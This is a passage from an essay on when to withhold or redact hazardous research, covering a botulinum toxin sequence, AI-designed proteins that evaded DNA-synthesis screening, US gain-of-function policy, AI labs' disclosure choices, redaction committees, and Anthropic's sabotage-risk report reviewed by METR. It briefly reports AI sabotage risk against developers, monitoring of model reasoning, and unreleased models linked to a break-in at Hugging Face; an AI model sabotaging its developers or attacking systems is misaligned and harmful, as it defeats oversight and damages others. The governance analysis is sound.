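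Withholding the sequence may still have slowed people down by preventing them from comparing it with known sequences. That comparison later showed that the toxin looked like a hybrid of familiar types. A specialist could have made it on a computer without handling anything poisonous, and the result would have been a good reason to repeat the antitoxin tests. Some experts were already doubtful. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, a letter to the journal, Johnson (2014), a scientist with 30 years' experience of the bacterium, called the new type "purported". With the sequence, other specialists could have supported or dispelled such doubts much sooner. Publishing it would probably have led people to suspect earlier that the claim was wrong, but they would still have needed the bacteria to prove it.

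The two years of unnecessary worry did limited harm, but if the California team had been right that the toxin was untreatable, keeping most laboratories from working on it for that long would have been a serious loss. Either way, the better plan was to give the bacteria and the sequence to a second qualified laboratory before announcing anything. This would have shared the sequence with only a few more trusted people and tested the claim that justified the secrecy. The secret German measurement of carbon went uncorrected because no one did a similar check.

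A holder who sets a condition for releasing withheld text should therefore also decide who will check whether the condition has been met. The condition "once an antitoxin is made" was based on the assumption that a new one would be needed. A better condition would have been "once a second laboratory has tested the existing antitoxins, or after a year, whichever comes first".

### AI-designed proteins and a gatekeeper

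Companies that make DNA to order commonly use software to check for dangerous requests. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that this software missed many AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins, and that updates greatly reduced the number it missed.

This case is much more like a software flaw than the flu papers are, because somebody could fix the problem. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes how the team sent its sequences to four developers of screening software. Once updated, each product missed only a few percent. The people who most needed the dangerous details therefore had them before the paper appeared, as the controller's manufacturer would if the researcher sent it all 30 pages.

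The team then had to decide what everyone else should see. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers recall that some of the people they consulted wanted full openness, so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on *tiered access*, in which more dangerous information is harder to obtain.

Anyone can read the finding, but only researchers who apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, can get the more sensitive material. This includes the AI-generated sequences for potential toxins and some of the software. IBBIS decides who has a legitimate reason to see it, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The authors and *Science* agreed to the restrictions but do not have to judge each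 request.

Having an outside organisation control access to the data has several advantages. If authors controlled it themselves, they might refuse critics or favour friends, and would have to keep answering requests after changing jobs. A journal could do the work, but editors aren't trained to check whether a stranger's laboratory is genuine. A private organisation may also avoid one of the likely problems from 2012, because the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, not non-profits. Export rules could still apply to readers abroad.

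The arrangement also helps with the problem in the botulinum case. A specialist who doubts the result can ask for the data and test it, instead of writing a letter to complain that the evidence is missing. Readers who don't qualify or don't apply still have to take part of the paper on trust.

The gatekeeper's protection depends on whom it admits. Suppose 200 people apply over several years, and two of them hide bad intentions. The reviewers reject 90% of dishonest applicants and mistakenly reject 5% of honest ones. About ten honest researchers then go without access, and there is still a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance that at least one dishonest applicant gets in. Suppose also that each of the 188 honest researchers admitted has a 0.1% chance each year of losing the files to a thief or sending them to the wrong person. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁸,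 or about 17%.

With these invented numbers, careless readers become a bigger risk than impostors after a couple of years. Stricter vetting would do little about carelessness. Limiting how many people hold copies would help more, and so would letting approved researchers run their analyses on a secure computer without downloading the files. If IBBIS published how many people applied, how many it refused and how many had lost data, outsiders could replace these guesses with real figures.

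Somebody also has to pay the reviewers for as long as the files are dangerous, which may be much longer than a research grant lasts. It isn't obvious when the restrictions should end. The screening updates were only a partial fix (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), so the withheld sequences could still help an attacker. Navaie's rule that every restriction needs a date or condition for review would fit well here, especially if the reviewers tested the old sequences against the latest screening software each time.

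The immediate danger may have been modest. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested harmless stand-ins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* and concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably produce working proteins that also escaped detection. But these tools are improving, and the team could make the files public later if the danger proved small.

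### What American policy requires now

When the board received the flu papers, the United States had no policy requiring anyone to look for such problems during the research. The government issued its first on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. It added more rules in 2014 and 2017, then combined and extended them in a single policy in 2024. The guidance for that policy included recommendations on communicating findings responsibly.

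The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter one. NIH then ended its support for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research (research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities) in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with too little oversight. It suspended its support for such research elsewhere. The order set deadlines for a replacement policy, but Reason (2025) reported in September that they had passed without one.

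The replacement came ten months later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers experiments that are meant or likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread or letting it infect new species, if the result could seriously damage society. The definition of serious damage explicitly includes an information hazard, so the danger of what an experiment would reveal can, in principle, be a reason not to fund it.

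The main steps are as follows:

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work meets the definition or might do so.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits, and to draw up a plan for keeping the work within the rules.
3. A single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency that would pay.
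4. If funded work later seems to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that the rules don't apply to them. The penalties and audits matter because the system depends on scientists recognising a danger in their own work, and a scientist who reports one risks losing the project.

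The policy is much less demanding about papers. Scientists' plans can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. If a journal asks authors to identify such research, they must describe their precautions and the status of their institution's review. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But the government only suggests that journals consider special review procedures, and it doesn't tell anyone how to redact a paper or who should receive the full text. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the government doesn't intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

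Much of this was unfinished when the policy appeared. The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 to set up the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements.

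The policy also doesn't bind every institution. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, including privately funded work, but the government only encourages other institutions to do the same. According to the policy, stopping the research everywhere in the country would take new legislation.

The rules would affect the cases above very differently. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, thinks they prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That seems right, since both teams made a virus spread in a new way, so under this policy NIH would have refused to fund the work and there would have been no papers to redact. The botulinum team found its toxin in a patient and didn't enhance anything, so it would probably still decide what to do with the sequence. Purely computational work is exempt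 unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. A team like Wittmann's would therefore still have to arrange restricted access itself.

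## Publishing or withholding AI capability research

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much of their research to publish. The decision is hardest for *capability research*, which makes AI systems able to do more, rather than safer. A paper on a better way to train a model may help another developer build a powerful system sooner, before anyone knows how to control it or has prepared for its misuse, even though the paper doesn't explain how to carry out an attack such as shutting down a waterworks.

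The most worrying reader of AI capability research is usually a competing laboratory with hundreds of skilled staff. Redacting a paper to keep information from such a laboratory is difficult, because its staff can fill in many of the gaps themselves.

### What a company can hold back

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide any release into its content, its timing and its distribution. The content of capability research has at least five parts:

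1. the method, meaning how the developers trained the model and on what data
2. the code and the trained weights
3. the model's outputs, such as answers, programs or proofs
4. the measured capability, such as test scores
5. the fact that a result exists

Publishing any of the first four also reveals the fifth. Weights are the most useful to someone who lacks skill or money, because anyone with a large enough computer can run them. They don't show how to train a better model, which a rival laboratory wants to know.

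Even when the AI field prided itself on openness, researchers rarely published everything about their work. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that researchers often left out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, then released them in stages. It initially published a paper describing the model, its test scores and samples of its writing, along with the weights of the smallest version, but not the training code or data. It released two bigger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

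That outcome didn't settle much, since it would have been the same whether the model was harmless or the release was well managed. Whittlestone and Ovadya record that some people supported the original decision but many prominent researchers criticised it. Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. The futility argument had some force because the paper explained the method. A team with enough computing power and patience could reproduce the full model without a new idea, as the two Brown students soon did.

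OpenAI made GPT-4 available to paying customers in March 2023. Its technical report gave the model's scores on many exams but omitted its size, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such models as its reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time.

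The two reasons, safety and competition, concern different harms. Bostrom's 2011 catalogue lists a *competitiveness hazard*, in which a rival grows stronger by learning something. If OpenAI loses customers because a rival copies its method, this harms OpenAI but not necessarily anyone else. A company worried about safety could still give the details in confidence to a government or to outside safety researchers, which a company worried only about competition would have little reason to do.

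### How much o1 helped DeepSeek

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering, whereas earlier models usually began their answer straight away. OpenAI had trained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Graphs in the announcement showed that accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising with more of this training, and with more computing time per question.

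OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it trained its reasoning model, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning. It also wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to please users.

A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. It had shown a preview after about ten weeks. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its training. The core of the training was fairly simple. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and it was rewarded for correct answers. An early version learned to write longer chains of reasoning without examples to copy.

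DeepSeek probably did not get the idea from o1's announcement, despite the timing. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, and had already applied it to mathematics. The ten weeks after o1's announcement would also have been very little time for a laboratory starting from nothing. Still, DeepSeek's paper credited o1 with being first to improve results by lengthening the reasoning, and OpenAI's graphs were a good argument for any rival to spend money on the approach.

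Suppose a laboratory has ten approaches to try, each takes a month to test, and exactly one works. If all ten look equally promising, it will need 5.5 months on average. An announcement that reveals the right one cuts this to one month and saves 4.5. Now suppose the laboratory already gives the right approach a 70% chance and tries it first. Its average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 months, so the same announcement saves only 1.5. (These numbers are invented.)

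DeepSeek was probably more like the second laboratory. The announcement may have saved it some months of hesitation, but it's hard to believe that it saved DeepSeek most of the work. Nobody can say exactly how much it helped, because there is no way to observe how DeepSeek would have progressed without hearing of o1.

Developers can improve a weak model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's written reasoning, and DeepSeek's paper showed how well this worked with R1's reasoning. OpenAI made this harder for rivals by hiding o1's reasoning, but it couldn't stop them from working out a method similar to o1's themselves.

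### A rumour about a mathematics problem

A case from September 2026 comes closer to testing the effect of a headline alone. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether they can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had spent almost a year on related problems. They used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

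OpenAI, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, said it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It said the rumours and a sharp improvement in an unreleased model prompted it to try all the open prize problems and a few others. Its agents, copies of the model working together, reached a solution to Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the company used about 10,000 agents and said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

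The rumour was apparently wrong. Buckmaster thought it referred to his work with Alpöge. They had solved three problems closely related to Navier–Stokes, but not the prize problem itself. Even so, the rumour led a well-funded competitor to start work within days. A company is much more willing to spend millions on a problem it thinks somebody has just solved.

OpenAI would probably have tried soon anyway. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the new model was solving many of them. The rumour therefore probably brought the attempt forward by only weeks or months.

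Other information may also have helped. OpenAI's solution took the same broad approach as the two mathematicians, who had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on that approach. OpenAI said it had not consulted the mathematicians' data for the result, but *«Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?»*, a Russian-language report in The Insider, quotes OpenAI's admission that it could not rule out a small indirect effect. OpenAI thought it unlikely, but possible, that data from their use of its products, with identities removed, might have helped improve its models.

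Buckmaster does not accuse OpenAI of stealing his work. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called Buckmaster's allegations about the company's conduct "false and inflammatory". Although the case is therefore good evidence that a rumour can start a race, it gives little support to the claim that OpenAI needed only a rumour to win.

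Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* concludes that if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish. Even that might not be enough for someone with a dangerous result. Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't published anything when the rumours began, so there was no document to redact.

### What companies held back in 2025 and 2026

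In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had made it harder for researchers to get permission to publish. Such a delay hides the existence of a result as well as the method behind it, provided nobody talks. DeepSeek took less than six months to follow o1, so a delay of that length could protect most of a lead in a fast-moving field.

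In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model itself from general release, giving access only to selected organisations. Early access let some defenders use it to search their own products for security flaws first.

In August Anthropic disclosed a model that the public couldn't use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) summarises a 186-page risk report in which the company described two successors to its Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff already "heavily used" the more capable one, Model 2, to write software and produce training data. The company considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for internal work, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

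OpenAI published its mathematics model's outputs but withheld nearly everything else. It had already published ten results from an unreleased model that summer. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI gave the cost of each success, under $2,000, but not how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

In September, OpenAI claimed more than 100 solutions to old problems without saying which ones. After mathematicians complained, it published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 families of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and statistics on the problems attempted. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds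 of Breakthroughs* reported that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI had withheld the prompts and the model's name.

Readers still can't calculate a success rate from those numbers, because several manuscripts may concern one problem and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. But they can see that the successes came from a much larger set of attempts.

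On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and published the model's work on two of them. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof related to the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven prize problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Checking the proof first is reasonable, but OpenAI announced the result straight away, so rivals learned of it while other mathematicians had nothing to check.

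The table compares what the public received in each case.

| Release | Method | Weights | Outputs | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Described in a paper | Smallest version only | Samples | Published |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Available to users | Published |
| o1, September 2024 | Outline only | Withheld | Answers, with reasoning summarised | Published |
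| R1, January 2025 | Described in a paper | Published | Answers and reasoning | Published |
| Model 2, August 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Mathematics manuscripts, October 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | 722 manuscripts | Statistics on attempts |
| Yang–Mills proof, October 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Only the claim of a proof |

### Racing, and safety research that makes models stronger

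The main argument for withholding is that publication helps rivals catch up and a close race is dangerous. Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose a laboratory two years ahead of the rest needs six months to make a powerful system safe. It can do that work and still finish first. If publishing everything shrinks its lead to three months, it would lose first place by taking the full six months, so it may skip some of the safety work.

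Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and thought that the long-term effects involved complicated trade-offs. He favoured partial openness that would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also thought that greater openness could reduce the chance that a small group would keep the benefits of AI to itself.

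The racing argument depends on what the leader does with its extra time. If o1's secrecy had given OpenAI six extra months and OpenAI had used them to train a stronger model, the delay would not have made the public any safer. The argument is much stronger for a company that has committed to using its lead for safety work, in terms that outsiders can check. It is weaker when several laboratories are about to find the same method, because keeping it secret then preserves only a small lead.

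Another argument is that safety research can reveal how to make models more capable. In one widely used technique, people choose the better of two answers from a model, which is then trained to give more answers like the ones they chose. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as a way to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used the technique to help turn a model that continued text into ChatGPT, whose success attracted a lot of money and competition.

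It isn't clear that withholding the 2017 paper would have been better. Without it, other companies might have released models that were harder to control, and somebody else would quite likely have thought of asking people which answer they preferred. But the example shows why a safety researcher can't assume her own results are harmless to publish.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to this worry more strictly than most. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. One purpose was to let its researchers follow an idea without first working out whether it was dangerous to share.

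Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a more graduated policy on 29 July 2022. It sorted information into secret, private and public, and only named people could know about secret projects. Under this kind of policy, staff decide who may know about a project while it is still under way, as the bird flu board had wanted.

MIRI's policy also made it harder for others to learn from its failures. In late 2020 the institute said that the main research it had kept private had made less progress than it had hoped, and that it was changing course. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas were wrong or merely difficult, and another group might now spend years repeating the work. A laboratory that withholds its successes for safety could at least publish the failures that offer no insight into improving capabilities, though these may sometimes be hard to identify.

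### What outsiders lose

Publishing research lets outsiders check it. When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, it included a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Outsiders found the mismatch within a month because they had both texts, but nobody outside the committee can make the same comparison for Yang–Mills.

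According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies publish significant results as soon as possible, with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also recommends that they explain how they chose the problems and say how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI's October release met some but not all of these recommendations.

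AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. That would avoid secret breakthroughs in mathematics, but a company that doesn't test a model on difficult problems may not find out how capable the model is until customers do.

Hardly anyone is in danger while waiting for a mathematical proof, but outsiders have more at stake when an unreleased model can attack computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, notes that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have prepared for the abilities of a model it didn't know existed.

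Mills describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use only. Some employees want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge how many employees hold each view or which models they mean. The spokesperson's point is sound whoever is right about the models, because a company may still be running a model it keeps internal, whereas withholding a report keeps its contents from attackers.

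Internal use also concentrates power. If companies reserve their strongest models for their own software development and research, they gain an advantage that nobody else can buy. Whittlestone and Ovadya gave this warning in 2019 about a model that wrote slightly incoherent paragraphs, and the warning applies much better to Model 2. After Mills's report appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

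Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or for commercial reasons. Hiding a training method protects profits and may also slow a dangerous race, so an honest company and a cynical one could publish the same report. The motive is clearer when a company accepts losses that only safety would justify. Keeping a finished model off the market loses sales, so it is better evidence of concern for safety than keeping a method secret. Letting independent people who don't compete with the company read the withheld details is better evidence still. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest established procedures for deciding what to publish, so that laboratories can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

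### Publishing a trade secret to argue for a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which disclosed figures on the company's *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. AI companies normally keep such figures secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wrote that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

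The figures measure how well each model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of the training data. A model that gave the actual next token a probability *p* scores −ln *p* for that token. The *log-perplexity* is the average of these scores over the whole sample, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of *L* corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of e^(−*L*). The percentages below assume natural logarithms, which are usual in this field.

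| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Internal model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The changes in the third column look small, but Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities have appeared along the way and that nobody knew beforehand where they would. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can do something specific to understand and monitor their models. One example he gives is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

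Besides stating OpenAI's position, the essay told rivals how pretraining was progressing. Some people had thought that it was running out of improvements. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that it was not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki used the curve to argue for a limit, but a rival that had cut its spending on pretraining during the flat years could take it as a reason to increase that spending again.

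He attributed the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, but didn't otherwise explain how OpenAI had achieved it. So publishing the numbers probably helped rivals only a little, especially the largest ones, which have their own pretraining results. In return, outsiders got numbers they could debate. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit, and Mowshowitz asked Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too.

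People also found weaknesses in the measure, several of which Pachocki had already admitted. Companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of how OpenAI had measured it. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. The long reasoning that made o1 much better than earlier models doesn't lower the score, so a limit based on perplexity alone wouldn't have covered it. Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well.

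The disclosure passes the test of accepting a disadvantage, though OpenAI could also benefit from a common limit. A limit would stop the leading company first, but it would also keep rivals from overtaking it while the limit was in force. The proposal could still be right, but other companies should ask who would be ahead when the limit took effect.

### Whether a company can redact a capability result

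As with the controller's six pages, cutting the method from a capability paper mainly hinders less skilled readers. Suppose that a full paper would save a leading rival six months and a small laboratory twelve. Suppose also that the headline alone would save the leading rival four months, because its staff can work out the rest, but would save the small laboratory only one. Cutting the method then takes away 11 of the small laboratory's 12 months, but only two of the leading rival's six. (These figures too are invented.)

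A company that mainly fears a race with its strongest competitors gains little by cutting the method from its paper. It also has to delay the announcement, as Google DeepMind reportedly did, and hope that the result doesn't get out first through staff, customers or rumours. If it mainly fears misuse by people with little money or skill, withholding the weights and the most dangerous outputs helps much more, and it can publish the test scores with less worry.

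A headline also helps rivals more when it surprises them. Everyone expected Anthropic to be working on a successor to Mythos 5, so competitors learned little from the disclosure of Model 2 about what to try next. Governments and the public still learned that a stronger model existed and that Anthropic's staff were relying on it. The o1 announcement was more useful to rivals because its graphs linked the improvement to a particular kind of training.

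A company can often disclose what a model can do without revealing how it built the model. It could announce that an internal model now finds serious software flaws much faster than the last one, and roughly when others might catch up, without saying whether the gain came from more data, longer reasoning or a new design. Defenders need the warning, but they can fix most of the flaws without knowing how the model that found them was trained.

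## Deciding, marking and checking a redaction

When a company announces a result without the method, or a researcher publishes 24 pages out of 30, readers have to trust a decision about text they can't see. The holder can give them better grounds for that trust by settling five matters in order:

1. who makes the decision
2. what to remove
3. how to mark the gap
4. who reads the full text and checks the result
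5. when somebody reviews the decision

### Why one holder should not decide alone

Suppose five people have the full controller report, any of them can put it online, and publishing it would be a mistake. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that all five judge correctly and the six pages stay private is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore 41%, and it rises to 65% with ten people.

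The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can affect any group in which one member can act for everyone. It can arise even when nobody has bad motives or unusually poor judgement, because the most optimistic member decides for the rest.

A vote greatly reduces the problem. The table shows how often the five holders would make the wrong decision under three rules, if each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging the case in either direction.

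| Rule | Chance of publishing when they shouldn't | Chance of withholding when they should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every member a veto reverses the curse, because the most nervous member decides for the rest. A veto makes sense if wrongly publishing would do far more harm than wrongly withholding, as it would with a document about a pathogen. For most documents, a majority vote works better.

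The figures hold only if the holders make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will all be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance of error is 10% under every rule. If the team that found the botulinum toxin had voted on the sequence, everyone would have relied on the same antitoxin results. A group therefore needs at least one member with different information.

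If the researcher doesn't know who else has found the flaw, she can't ask them to vote, but she can still consider what they would probably decide. If several capable teams are likely to have found the flaw already and none has published, they may have had a good reason not to. This is weak evidence, because perhaps nobody else has found the flaw.

### A committee that signs its decisions

Navaie proposes a committee for each restriction on AI safety research. He warns that without a procedure, an exception for information hazards could become a cover for selective secrecy. The committee would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the field.

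A company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. But if it claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, it must still name an outside reviewer. For claims used to justify a system's release or a government decision, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on people.

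The committee fills in a form with five parts and signs it. A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. For the controller report, the form might look like this:

| Part of the form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Anyone with access to a plant's network could type in the commands and stop a town's water supply |
| How plausible and how serious the harm is | Full publication might triple the chance of a successful attack |
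| Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would help | Yes, because plants can protect themselves without the six pages |
| Level of disclosure | 24 pages for the public, all 30 for the manufacturer |
| Date or condition for another look | When the manufacturer ships a repair, or after six months, whichever comes first |

The form has no question about what defenders would lose, so a committee could describe the danger correctly and still approve a restriction that does more harm than good. A sixth part could cover who needs the removed text and how they will get it.

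After the decision, the committee publishes a short log entry. It gives the level of disclosure, the categories of material withheld (but not the material itself), the review date and the names of the members who signed.

Anyone may then appeal on one of three grounds: that the restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction has continued past its review date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

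People outside the committee will struggle to appeal on the first ground, because they haven't seen the withheld text and must argue from the log. A log entry that reads "technical details" gives them almost nothing to dispute, whereas "a working sequence of commands for one controller" lets an engineer argue that the error codes, at least, should be public. The more specific entry also reveals to an attacker that the commands exist, but he could guess that from the 24 pages.

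Navaie wants the people who decide on a redaction to be named publicly, because people tend to take more care over decisions they have signed and because a critic then knows whom to question. But a thief could also use the names to work out whose computers may hold the full text. That risk seems acceptable for most AI safety research. For a weapon design, an inspector could keep the names private instead.

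The protocol also has no rule for deciding when the committee is divided, and it gives a seat to the lead researcher, who may want either publicity or secrecy.

To support his case for outside checks, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He judged the papers alone, and because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. The finding suggests that outsiders seldom check such claims, but it isn't evidence about how well his committees would work.

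### Marking the cuts in Anthropic's first risk report

Anthropic's risk reports show several of these steps in practice. In autumn 2025 the company published a pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that an AI system, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

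Anthropic prepared one version with redactions and one without. Anthropic (2025) says it made the redacted text available to its internal Stress-Testing Team, to its technical employees more broadly and to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It asked METR and the Stress-Testing Team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions on four criteria:

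| Criterion | What METR considered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The kind and amount of material removed | Fairly small cuts about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Whether the public reasons were sound | The cuts fitted the two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets |
| Balance | Whether the company's interests outweighed the public's interest in openness | A reasonable balance, since publishing the text would have helped little or done harm |
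| Materiality | Whether the removed text affected METR's disagreements with the report | Only the text comparing the models mattered to its assessment of the claims |

It helps to judge materiality separately from justification, because an entirely justified cut can still remove the evidence for a conclusion. For example, METR thought Anthropic was right to hide the text comparing the models, but without that text the public could not check the related claims.

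METR accepted that the details would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. But readers should be able to tell whether each redaction protects the public or the company, and a one-word label beside it would be enough.

Anthropic marked every cut where it occurred. Suppose the company cuts something from five of a report's 100 paragraphs, and a reader's conclusion depends on 20 of the 100. If the cuts fall at random, there is a 68% chance that at least one of those 20 paragraphs has lost something. The reader can tell which ones if the company marks each cut, but not if the report carries only a general notice that it was redacted.

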